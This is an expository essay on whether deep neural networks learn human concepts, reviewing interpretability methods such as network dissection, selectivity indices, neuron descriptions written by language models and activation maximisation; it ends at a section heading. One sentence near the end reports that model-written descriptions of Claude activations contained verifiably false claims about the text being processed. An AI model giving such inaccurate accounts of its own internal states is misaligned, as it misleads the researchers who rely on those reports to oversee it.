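# Do deep neural networks learn human concepts? How to test the claim, and what the tests have found

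## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the numbers inside the network, adjusting them until the outputs are mostly right. The trained network often works very well, but nobody can tell how it works by looking at the numbers. Interpretability research tries to find out. One of its best-known ideas is that a network trained only to sort pictures or continue sentences ends up with the concepts people use, such as "edge", "wheel" or "noun", and that a researcher with the right tools can locate each one in the network.

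Freiesleben (2023) notes in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that if networks do learn human concepts, this would explain why they perform as well as they do and give us some reason to think that human concepts arise from the effort to predict things well. Some tools already explain a network's decisions to its users by assuming that its units stand for human concepts, and those explanations are wrong if the assumption is false.

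### How a network computes and learns

The basic part is the *unit*. In a fully connected network, a unit takes the numbers x₁, x₂, … that come out of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function g:

a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ)

A common choice for g is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The result, a, is the unit's *activation* for that input. A *layer* is a row of units that all take their inputs from the previous layer. The input layer might hold the brightness of every pixel, and the output layer holds a score for every possible answer. The layers between them are called hidden layers.

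Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, moves the weight a small step in that direction, and repeats this over many examples. The loss depends only on the final answer, so an image classifier trained to predict labels isn't directly trained to detect wheels. If one of its hidden layers responds to wheels, that response is a by-product of learning to get the labels right. Researchers call such by-products emergent concepts.

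In a convolutional network, the standard design for images for most of the 2010s, each activation depends only on a small neighbourhood of the layer below, and the same small set of weights is applied at every position in the picture. Each set of weights therefore produces a map of activations, called a channel, with high values wherever its pattern occurs. Here, a "unit" in a convolutional network means one channel. Transformers, the design behind current chatbots, cut text into short pieces and keep a list of activations for each piece at each layer. A mechanism called attention lets the calculation for one piece draw on the others.

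Such a system could hold a concept in two ways. In a *local code*, one unit stands for one concept, while in a *distributed code*, a pattern over many units represents the concept, and each of those units takes part in several concepts. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton making this distinction in 1986, when he contrasted networks in which the pattern as a whole has meaning with "one-unit-one-concept" systems. A distributed code can represent more concepts with the same number of units. Ten on-off units can represent only ten concepts in a local code, but they can form 1,024 different patterns, although these interfere with each other when several concepts are present at once. A useful intermediate idea is a *direction*, a weighted combination of a layer's units. A single unit is a direction in which every other unit has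 zero weight.

### The popular view, and three claims inside it

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is perhaps the best-known statement of this view. The team say they spent thousands of hours studying individual units of InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier. They report edge and curve detectors in its early layers and detectors for floppy ears and wheels in later ones. They say the network combines features such as eyes, snout, fur and tongue to detect a dog's head, and wheels and windows to detect a car. From this they propose three claims about neural networks in general: understandable features are the basic parts, weights connect these features into circuits that carry out readable algorithms, and similar features and circuits appear in different models. They call these claims "deliberately speculative" and say that the research community is divided over them.

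David Bau and colleagues had made a similar case in 2017 with network dissection, a method that scores how well a unit's activity matches image regions that people have labelled. Freiesleben reads them as holding that a network can be broken down into a hierarchy of concepts, from colours and shapes up to objects and scenes. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, describes a typical finding from this group's work. A network trained to classify scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar" contained a unit that seemed to detect airplanes, although "airplane" was not one of the classes it had to predict.

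The popular view runs together three claims.

1. **The learning claim:** networks trained on ordinary tasks learn human concepts at all.
2. **The hierarchy claim:** the concepts get more complex from layer to layer.
3. **The single-unit claim:** individual units store the concepts, one to a unit.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. A network might learn "wheel" but represent it as a pattern over two hundred channels, which would make the learning claim true and the single-unit claim false. It might have a clear wheel unit in an early layer and a clear edge unit in a late one, which would make the hierarchy claim false. Or it might build complex features from simple ones and give each its own unit, but the features might be textures that no person has ever had a use for, so they would not be human concepts.

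The people associated with the popular view don't all hold the whole of it either. Freiesleben names Olah and colleagues as perhaps the strongest proponents of the single-unit claim. That description fits their essay's emphasis, which is mostly on single neurons, better than it fits their definitions. They define a feature as a direction, and they describe one InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They call such a unit *polysemantic* and admit that these units are a major obstacle to their programme. A network in which no single unit was meaningful but many directions were would still fit their view reasonably well.

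The learning claim also depends on what "human" means. For Freiesleben, a concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. This definition is easy to meet, and what meets it changes over time. "Smartphone" is a human concept today but was not one a century ago. Olah and colleagues found units that respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and blur on the other, apparently to help detect the edges of objects. They had not expected such units, but once they described these "high-low frequency detectors," other people could use and discuss the concept. It then counted as human by Freiesleben's definition, although the network had not changed. A tester who wants the learning claim to be falsifiable should therefore list the concepts before examining the network.

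High accuracy does not settle the learning claim either. Freiesleben imagines a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It could use the shapes that define the two classes, or cues people also use, such as shoelaces. It could also use a knitted texture that is very reliable but that people ignore, or a background colour that happens to appear with shoes in these photographs. All four strategies can produce the same score on the same test images.

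### The objection

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, list the popular view that deep neural networks learn human concepts among the misconceptions in explainable AI. They agree that it would be fantastic if networks reasoned with our concepts, but give four reasons for pessimism.

*Regularisation* covers changes to training, such as penalties on large weights, that are meant to make a network do better on new data. Dropout, a common form, switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so a network that relies on one unit for a job can't do that job whenever the unit is off. Freiesleben and König conclude that such methods force the network to spread its information across units. They also argue that units which fire in the presence of a concept do not share its causal role. Removing the supposed wing unit from a bird classifier, they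 say, changes its predictions about birds with different wings marginally or not at all.

Freiesleben and König next argue that people share concepts partly because they have to talk to one another, which a classifier's training doesn't require. People also face many different tasks, whereas a network with one simple task can often rely on a shortcut. Their last argument concerns *activation maximisation*, which searches for an input that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. The resulting images, some of them strikingly wing-like or dog-like, did much to popularise the view that networks learn human concepts. Freiesleben and König reply that the result is extremely sensitive to the starting image and is likely to contain other forms and small shapes that human viewers filter out.

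These arguments count against different things. The points about dropout and removal count against the single-unit claim but not the learning claim, because a concept spread over a hundred units would likely survive the loss of one. The complaint about pictures weakens one piece of evidence, but a unit could stand for wings even if every picture of it were misleading. Only the argument from communication and shortcuts bears on whether networks learn human concepts. It gives a reason to expect networks to differ from us, but it doesn't measure a difference.

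Each of the four leads to an experiment. Researchers can train the same network with and without dropout and compare how much information single units carry. They can remove a unit and count the new errors, or start the image search from many different points and check whether the resulting pictures are similar. They can also compare the categories a network forms with those people form. Before running any of these experiments, they need to decide what result would show that a network represents a concept.

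### Two conditions for representing a concept

Freiesleben offers such a standard, based on two things that concepts do for people. Concepts let people sort things, so someone who has the concept "metro" can tell that it applies to the systems in Munich and London but not to a tram stop. Concepts also enable people to do new things, so a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. In his account, a model represents a learned concept C in one of its parts, U, if two corresponding conditions hold.

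- **Co-activation:** U is active when the model receives instances of C.
- **Functional role:** removing or manipulating U takes away or changes what C does in the model's predictions.

A toy case shows why he wants both. Suppose a bird classifier has three units in its last hidden layer, one for beaks, one for feathers and one for wings. The wing unit is flawless. It outputs 5 whenever a bird's wing is in view and 0 otherwise. The network then computes

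bird score = 2 × beak + 1 × feathers + 0 × wing

and answers "bird" if the score is above 4. A photograph of a gull gives beak 2, feathers 1 and wing 5, so the score is 5 and the answer is "bird". Now fix the wing unit at zero, an operation called *ablation*. The score is still 5. Next take a pigeon flying away from the camera, with beak 0, feathers 3 and wing 5. The score is 3 and the network answers "not a bird", although the best clue in the picture was sitting in its own hidden layer. A researcher who only records activations would report a perfect wing detector. The unit meets the co-activation condition and fails the functional-role condition, because the rest of the network makes no use of it.

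Outgoing weights of exactly zero are a simplification. The training signal reaches a unit through its outgoing weights, so a unit with effectively none would be unlikely to become a wing detector. But a wing detector's outgoing weights can be very small, or their effects can cancel in later layers, and its recorded activations would look just as good.

Read literally, the first condition is too permissive. A unit that outputs 1 for every image and feeds strongly into the bird score would meet both conditions for representing "wing", because it is active whenever a wing is present and removing it severely impairs the recognition of birds, including their wings. Co-activation therefore has to mean that the unit is active for instances of the concept and much less active for other things, and a test has to include those other things.

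Freiesleben deliberately leaves U open. It can be a unit, a set of weights or some combination of parts, so the same two conditions apply to directions and distributed codes. This matters when a test on a single unit comes out negative. If two units both carry "wing" and the classifier needs only one of them, removing either one alone changes nothing, but the pair still meets the conditions. He also allows that real models will mostly meet the conditions only approximately, but doesn't say how close they must come. A network would persuade him of the single-unit claim if its individual units co-activated with human concepts and removing those units destroyed what the concepts do for the predictions. He considers the evidence for this weak, but he is less skeptical of the learning claim and thinks it likely that networks learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

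Defenders also offer evidence beyond co-activation. Olah and colleagues give seven lines of evidence for their curve detectors. They tested what makes the units fire, using optimised images, photographs, synthetic curves, and photographs rotated until one unit stops firing and its neighbour starts. They also studied the wiring. They read a curve-detecting algorithm off the incoming weights, checked that later units for circles and spirals use the curve units as expected, and replaced the learned weights with hand-written ones that largely mimic the originals. The evidence about later units is partial evidence of Freiesleben's functional role. But curves are an easy case. Sceptics doubt the complex features, such as dog heads, and Olah and colleagues concede that some of these checks take a lot of effort for such features.

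### The dispute over the criterion

Not everyone would accept Freiesleben's two conditions as they stand. A basic difficulty is knowing *which* concept a unit responds to. Räz distinguishes a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes inferential relations, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs. Every detection method he reviews relies on a person to specify or recognise the concept through a limited set of examples, and those examples fit many meanings. Where we see a plane, he suggests, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Methods that choose from a fixed list of labels can also go wrong because the right label may not be on the list.

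Freiesleben's second condition does not solve this problem. If every shiny tube in the test images is a plane, a unit that detects shiny tubes will also activate for planes, and removing it will harm the recognition of planes. The unit would then meet both conditions for the concept "plane" even though it detects tubes. Freiesleben places Räz among those who find the evidence for single units compelling, but Räz is more guarded in his published article. He calls the existing methods unreliable and says that networks do not represent concepts only in individual neurons. He does think there is evidence that networks learn real relations between concepts, such as airplanes and hangars. He would be more confident, though still without proof, if several methods with different weaknesses independently found the same concept. He would also want tests on synthetic data whose makers have labelled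 the intermediate concepts as well as the final classes.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, thinks much of the debate depends on an ambiguity in the word "representation". In the functional sense, common in neuroscience and machine learning, a representation is an internal state that contributes to behaviour, and networks trivially have those. In the relational sense, common in the philosophy of science, a representation stands for some aspect of a thing outside the model. Relational representation comes in degrees. At one end is ordinary linear regression, where nearly every term has a meaning one can state. Duede puts deep networks at the other end, with models like the lattice gas, in which points moving on a grid reproduce the large-scale flow of a fluid, although the parts of the model do not correspond to parts of any real fluid.

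Duede mainly argues that the usual evidence assumes what it should show. He cites a materials-science study of a network that predicts the formation enthalpy of compounds, the heat taken up or given off when they form. The study reports that early layers group chemical elements by their place in the periodic table and later layers respond to interactions between elements, and it concludes that the network had learned essential knowledge of the domain. Duede replies that nobody disputes that the layers transform information, but reading the transformations as chemistry needs a separate justification. Appealing to distributed codes does not provide one either. If each unit stands for a set of items and the active units together pick out one, we have again assumed that single units have contents. If every unit helps represent every content, then retraining the network or changing one weight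 alters what all of them contribute, and there is no reason to expect a unit to mean anything in particular.

To persuade Duede, one would have to explain, in a regular and systematic way, what most of the hidden units and weights mean in terms of the thing modelled. A single wing unit that met both of Freiesleben's conditions would be far from enough. This seems to me to be a demand about whole networks, and even if no network meets it, one can still ask whether a network has learned the concept of a wing. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, would resist any single verdict on a whole network, on the ground that it may contain several vehicles of representation in several formats.

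Concepts, even on the modest account Boge adopts, are stable across situations, open to revision, and connected to other concepts. He therefore credits networks with something less, which he calls *functional concept proxies*. A part of a network is a proxy, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal roles as a concept would in every task in the set, but not in at least one task outside it. Ablation, or switching off part of a network, can show that the part is a candidate proxy. When Bau and colleagues switched off the "tree" units of an image-generating network, trees disappeared from its pictures. For Boge, a result like this shows only that the units play a concept's causal roles in that one task.

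The evidence that they are merely proxies comes from mistakes. The same image generator had units that produced visual artefacts, such as greyish-violet smudges, in its pictures. No person who has the concept "bed" would come to connect beds with smudges, Boge argues, and so the better explanation is that the network had learned correlations between patches of pixels. He anticipates the reply that it had simply learned the further concept "greyish-violet smudge", and thinks this stretches the word too far. (By Freiesleben's definition a smudge would qualify, since people can talk about smudges perfectly well.)

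Boge's comparison with brain damage helps show what he would count as a real concept. Patients with Alzheimer's disease who miss an item in one task, such as naming, are likely to miss it in others, such as sorting or matching words to pictures. A part of a network that was similarly involved in many tasks, and that could form new connections to other meaningful parts, would be a much stronger candidate for a concept. He doubts that training on a single objective can produce such a part, though he allows that attributing concepts may be more defensible for systems with several kinds of input.

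Mistakes matter in a different way to Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, who takes conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse and turns them into tests for language models. She considers a system performing a task, and asks when a pattern of activations at some point inside it represents a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. Harding proposes three criteria:

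- **Information:** the activations bear information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to get the property wrong.

Information and use are closely related to co-activation and functional role. Researchers usually test for information with a probe, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes as a separate classifier that takes a network's activations as input and makes a prediction from them. A probe's success is not enough by itself. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cautions that it is "less obvious" what one may infer from that success, and a probe would easily find the idle wing unit in the toy classifier above. To test for use, Harding defines an intervention on the activations that she calls *ablate*.

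The misrepresentation criterion has no counterpart in Freiesleben. Harding includes it because we want to explain failures as well as successes. In her example, a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. We might say that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb, but this explains the error only if some internal state can stand for "verb" and be wrong. Roughly, a state is wrong when it leads the rest of the system to treat the input as having a property it lacks. This idea helps with polysemantic units. Suppose a unit fires for both cats and the fronts of cars. If the later layers then treat a car as a cat, the unit has misrepresented the car. If they treat it as a car, with the help of other units, the unit is taking part in two codes. We can't tell these cases apart by recording the unit alone. Harding would look for all three criteria, using two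 further interventions, *modify* and *correct*, for misrepresentation. But she offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

Other papers treat the third block, misrepresentation, as unnecessary. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) keeps close equivalents of information and use but considers misrepresentation redundant for its own purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it outright, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that Harding's account loses generality by tying representation to a particular task. Under her account, if a unit represents wings for the task of naming birds, one has to test again to find out whether it also does so for the task of counting birds.

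## Measuring whether a unit responds to a concept

Co-activation is the easier of Freiesleben's two conditions to test, because it only requires recording activations. But a convolutional unit outputs a map of activations for every photograph, and a concept such as "airplane" occupies a region of some photographs. Researchers therefore have to decide how strong an activation counts as active, and how much overlap between the active region and the concept's region counts as a match.

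### Network dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) settled both questions in advance, in the same way for every unit and concept. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) later used the method with slightly different settings. The method has five steps.

1. Collect photographs with an outline around each region that shows a known concept. The 2017 version combines existing labelled collections and covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. In the 2020 version a second network draws the outlines, for 1,825 concepts.
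2. Run the photographs through the network and find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 1% of all positions (0.5% in the 2017 version). The unit counts as "on" wherever it exceeds this level.
3. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the photograph, and compare the area where the unit is on with the outlines of each concept, over the whole set of photographs.
4. Give the unit the label of the concept it matches best.
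5. Call the unit a detector for that concept if the match scores above 0.04.

The score is called *intersection over union*, or IoU. For a unit u and a concept c,

IoU(u, c) = (pixels where u is on and c is present) / (pixels where u is on, or c is present, or both)

Intersection over union is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose the photographs contain a million pixels, buses cover 50,000 of them (5%), and the unit is on for 10,000 (1%). If the unit is on only inside buses, the intersection is 10,000 and the union is 50,000, so the score is 0.20. If it is on at random, about 500 of its pixels will fall on buses, and the score is 500 / 59,500, or about 0.008. For a score of 0.04, about 2,300 of its 10,000 pixels must fall on buses, which means 77% of its active area lies on something else.

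The same arithmetic gives quite different results for larger and smaller concepts, always for a unit that is on for 1% of the pixels:

| Concept covers | Best possible IoU | IoU by chance | Share of the unit's active area on the concept at IoU 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of pixels | 0.10 | 0.001 | 4% |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.005 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.008 | 23% |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.010 | 81% |

A concept that covers more than a quarter of all pixels can't reach 0.04 at all, however well the unit tracks it.

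Freiesleben finds the published scores unimpressive because even the best units reach only about 0.30, which he reads as a 30% match. He also objects that the cut-off of 0.04 is unexplained. He is mostly right about the cut-off. Bau and colleagues did give a reason in 2017, which was that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. That is a fair reason for using 0.04 to compare networks, but it doesn't justify calling a unit a bus detector when three quarters of its active area may lie on something else.

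His reading of the high scores is less fair. The method fixes the size of a unit's active area regardless of the concept's size, so a score of 1 is impossible for nearly every concept. In the example above, the unit behaves perfectly, never firing outside a bus, and still scores 0.20. Even the network that draws the outlines in the 2020 version, which is built only to outline things, averages an IoU of just 23.4% on objects. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) found bus and airplane units that scored above 0.25 in two networks, and by that standard they match their concepts very well.

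A unit with a low score can also be a good detector. In 2020 Bau and colleagues dissected VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Unit 150 in its last convolutional layer matched "airplane" best, with an IoU of 9.0%. They then tested the unit on ImageNet, where each photograph has one of 1,000 object labels, two of them for kinds of airplane. They classified a photograph as "airplane" whenever the unit's peak activation exceeded a fixed threshold. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the share of airplane photographs above the threshold and the share of other photographs below it. Guessing would give 50%. IoU measures how well a unit outlines an object, but a unit can detect an airplane without outlining it. For example, a unit that fired only on tails would overlap poorly with whole airplanes but could still pick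 out nearly every photograph with an airplane in it.

### How many units to a concept

The single-unit claim also requires one unit per concept, but several units can match the same concept, and many concepts match no unit. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, 512 units matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, and several units shared a label such as "airplane" or "head". In ResNet, a deeper network, Freiesleben counts up to 37 airplane units and notes that only about a quarter of the labelled concepts match any unit.

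Units with the same label may not be duplicates. Zhou and colleagues observe that detectors for one category respond to different-looking examples of it, so the 37 airplane units may divide airplanes by viewpoint or background into narrower groups that the label set doesn't name. Unmatched concepts are harder to interpret. A concept may have no matching unit because it doesn't help the network classify scenes, because a combination of units represents it, or because it is too large for any unit to reach the cut-off. Units matched 51 of the 335 object classes (about 15%) but only 22 of the 1,452 parts (under 2%). Most of the part labels, however, came from cutting every object into top, bottom, left and right halves, and the lack of a unit for the left half of a sofa is little evidence that a network has failed to learn a human concept.

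Giving each unit only one label hides the fact that some units are polysemantic, or respond to more than one concept. Bau and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, that responds to both horses and dogs, and one that responds to both jets and white ellipsoids. Later methods allow compound labels. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) lists some that search for logical combinations such as "cat OR dog" and describes others that use weighted sums such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. Compound labels fit polysemantic units better, but a formula with enough terms can fit almost any unit, so a long formula is no longer evidence for the single-unit claim.

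People don't always agree with the labels either. In the 2017 study, crowd workers looked at the 15 image patches that activated a unit most and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, they accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The method labelled one unit "chequered", while people called it a window detector. This is the problem Räz raised, that many meanings can fit the same set of examples.

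### The random-rotation control

Because there are more than a thousand concepts, almost any unit might match at least one label a little. Bau and colleagues therefore asked whether single units match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of units do. Earlier work had suggested that they don't.

Rotating a layer tests whether training has lined up concepts with single units. In a layer with one unit for wheels and one for windows, a 45-degree rotation replaces them with two mixtures, one proportional to wheel + window and the other to window − wheel. No information is lost, because a later layer can undo the rotation, but neither new unit stands for a single concept. The total number of matches between units and concepts would fall if training had lined up concepts with single units, but would stay about the same if meaningful directions were everywhere, because new matches would replace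 the old ones.

Applying a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer reduced the number of distinct concepts with at least one matching unit by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced the count less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two versions of the network, and the count dropped in both. When they retrained the layers above a rotated layer, the network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without a rotation.

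Randomly rotating the layer reduces the count of matches to about a fifth, which is the best evidence from recordings that single units are special. It shows that the matches are not simply an effect of having many labels, and that something about training puts concepts on single units more often than chance would. But since a fifth of the count remains, some matches at the 0.04 level occur even for arbitrary directions in the layer. The network can also classify equally well from the rotated layer, so it doesn't need concepts on single units to be accurate.

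### Other measures, other verdicts

Network dissection needs outlines. With only a class label for each photograph, a researcher can compare average activations instead. The *class selectivity index*, which Morcos and colleagues used in 2018, is

selectivity = (μ_A − μ_¬A) / (μ_A + μ_¬A)

where μ_A is the unit's mean activation over images of class A, its preferred class, and μ_¬A is its mean over all other images. A unit that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds only to A scores 1. A score of 0.5 means that the class mean is three times the other mean, and 0.92 means that it is 24 times as high.

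*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) applied this index and several other measures to about 5,200 hidden units of AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs the network classified correctly. Its main example is a unit that seems to detect Monarch butterflies.

| Measure | Result for the butterfly unit |
|---|---|
| Share of the 60 most activating images that show Monarchs | 0.98 |
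| Class selectivity | 0.92 |
| Informedness at the best threshold | 0.82 |
| Share of all Monarch images that are among those 60 | 0.05 |
| Share of images above the best threshold that are not Monarchs | over 0.99 |

Informedness is the share of Monarch images above the threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. By the first two measures, this unit is an excellent detector, but its activation is zero for 72 Monarch photographs, and almost all the images above its best threshold show something else. Across all the units, the measures correlate only weakly or moderately, at 0.38 or less.

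The class selectivity index performs poorly in the comparison. Many units are inactive for most images, which pushes μ_¬A towards zero and the index towards 1. Gale and colleagues construct a unit that responds to a single image of a class and to nothing else, and it scores 1. They construct another that responds strongly to every image but always slightly more to those of one class, and it scores only 0.06, although its top images all come from that class. The index also gives odd results for real units. One scores 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but orangutans are the most common class among the images that activate it most.

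Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers. The 99% figure sounds worse than it is, because only 1,241 of the images show Monarchs. A unit that fired for every Monarch and for one in ten of the other images would raise about 72,000 false alarms, so over 98% of the images above its threshold would be wrong. Informedness doesn't depend on how rare the class is. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so airplane unit 150 has an informedness of about 0.71. That is lower than the informedness of the unit that Gale and colleagues refuse to call a butterfly detector, yet the other group presents unit 150 as an airplane detector. The two groups therefore disagree less about how units behave than about which units to call detectors, and Gale and colleagues admit that the required level is "a terminological point".

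The amount of error still matters for the single-unit claim. A unit with this many false alarms could help the network recognise butterflies when combined with many other units, but it would be too unreliable on its own.

They also re-examined units that network dissection had labelled "bus", using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them of buses. Buses made up fewer than 60 of the 100 most activating images for every one of these units. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for buses had none in its top 100. This is a serious mismatch, although the test is somewhat harsh because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so a street scene with a bus in the background counts as an error.

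Finally, they tested whether people can name what activation-maximisation images show. Over 300 volunteers looked at panels of 100 such images, all made for the same unit of AlexNet, and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. For units in the output layer, which are trained to match named classes, 71% of the answers were yes. For the two hidden layers tested, about 21% were. At least 80% of the viewers saw a common object for only 4.3% of the units in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% in the fully connected layer after it. For those units, the object they named matched the class of the unit's most activating photograph about a third of the time in the convolutional layer and a quarter of the time in the fully connected layer. The volunteers were told to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so the result is evidence against hidden units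 that respond to objects, but it doesn't show whether hidden units respond to simpler concepts.

### Describing neurons in language models

For text, researchers have mostly started with a neuron rather than a concept. They collect the sentences that activate the neuron most and look for what these have in common. They do this because text has no outlines to compare with a unit's activations, and nobody has a complete list of the concepts a sentence might contain.

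*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that the concept a neuron seems to respond to can depend on the dataset used to test it. The paper examined the final layer of BERT, a transformer language model from 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, which made it look like a neuron for song titles. Among sentences from Wikipedia, those that most activated the same neuron described events and began with a date, such as "On 16 June 2006". In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

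To see how common this is, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections, without knowing how the team had chosen each set. They agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of those that most activated a random direction (a random mixture of neurons), and 14% of sets drawn at random. A typical neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the neuron represents anything, since annotators find patterns about as often for random directions.

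Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to several causes. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different part of the space in each collection. Sentences close together in that space tend to resemble each other anyway, so any group of neighbouring sentences is likely to show a pattern. In the Quora collection, the most unusual 1% of sentences accounted for 48% of the top activations, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons. Annotators also differed greatly in how readily they saw patterns. But for 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or steadily less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, in all four collections. That is far more than chance would produce, but far below the 23% to 30% within a single collection.

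This result doesn't necessarily contradict the rotation control, in which random directions did much worse than units, because the two studies used different networks and different measures. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the top images for a random mixture of AlexNet's units could look like a consistent set of heads, even though the mixture's IoU over the whole dataset was low. Looking only at top examples might therefore have produced the same illusion in vision.

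Since 2023, language models have taken over much of the annotators' work. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, credits the approach to Bills and colleagues, who proposed it for every neuron of the language model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to predict the neuron's activations on new text, and the description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations (*Self-Ablating Transformers*, 2025). *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the procedure to models that take both images and text, using GPT-4o to write the descriptions.

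This is a better test than reading top examples, because the description has to predict the neuron's activity. How much better it is depends on which passages are used for scoring. Most neurons are inactive most of the time, so Bills and colleagues drew half of the test passages from those that activate the neuron most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this kind of sampling can miss descriptions that are too broad. If a neuron fires for dogs and cats but not for bears, monkeys or flamingos, the description "animal" fits all of its top examples as well as "pet" does. Only passages about animals that don't activate the neuron can show that "animal" is too broad, and a test made up largely of top examples contains few of them.

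They turned this into two checks on 18 scoring methods. Both start with a neuron and its correct concept. One deletes half of the concept's labels at random, which makes it too narrow, and the other adds as many false labels as there are true ones, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall both times. Scores based only on top examples never fell when false labels were added. Correlation on a mixture of top and random examples fell for only 60% of neurons, although ordinary correlation over the whole dataset fell for almost all. The difference between mean activations, which is the numerator of the class selectivity index, often failed to fall when labels were deleted, as one would expect, because the average over a random half of a concept's examples is about the same as the average over all of them. IoU passed both checks, so network dissection uses a sounder measure than most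 of its successors, whatever one thinks of the 0.04 cut-off.

The descriptions themselves do worse. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 descriptions that Bills and colleagues had scored very highly, and found that their F1 scores were relatively low. (F1 is low if a description misses many of the neuron's activations or predicts many that don't happen.) The checks explain how the same descriptions can score high on one measure and low on the other.

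Researchers still test this way. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses GPT-4o to judge descriptions of directions in a language model against 10 top-activating words and 15 random ones. Fifteen random words will rarely include one that fits the description but doesn't activate the direction, which is what would show that the description is too broad.

A newer method describes a layer's whole activation instead of one neuron's. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) summarises work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in which one language model describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone, so prediction is part of the method. In tests on three of Anthropic's Claude models, the descriptions were readable and informative, but they also contained verifiably false claims about the text the model was processing, and further training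 did not make these claims rarer.

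## Producing an image by activation maximisation

Activation maximisation uses the network itself to construct an image that makes a unit respond strongly. The researcher then looks at the image to work out what the unit detects. The method needs no collection of photographs, whereas recordings only show how a unit responds to the inputs a researcher has. Recordings also often leave open which part of an input matters. For example, a unit that fires for photographs of lawn mowers on grass may be responding to the mower, the grass or both.

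### The basic search

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method. They looked for

x* = the x that maximises a(x), among all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is the list of pixel values, a(x) is the unit's activation, and ‖x‖ is the length of x as a vector, which they hold at a fixed value ρ. Without such a limit, the search could often raise the activation for ever just by increasing the contrast. The procedure is:

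1. Choose a unit and freeze the network's weights.
2. Fill an image with random pixel values.
3. Compute the gradient ∂a/∂x, which gives, for every pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter.
4. Take a small step uphill: x ← x + ε ∂a/∂x.
5. Rescale the image to length ρ.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the activation stops rising.

The search uses almost the same calculation as training, but it changes the image instead of the weights. For a unit in the first layer, the result is a picture of the unit's own weights, because the unit only weights the pixels and adds them up. There is no such formula for deeper units, and the search may stop at a local maximum, an image that activates the unit more strongly than all similar images but is not the best one overall.

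Erhan and colleagues tried activation maximisation on small networks trained on handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels) and on patches of natural photographs (12 × 12). The method produced shapes resembling digits for some third-layer units and corners for others. They also tested each image on the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit they had made it for.

### Why the plain search produces noise

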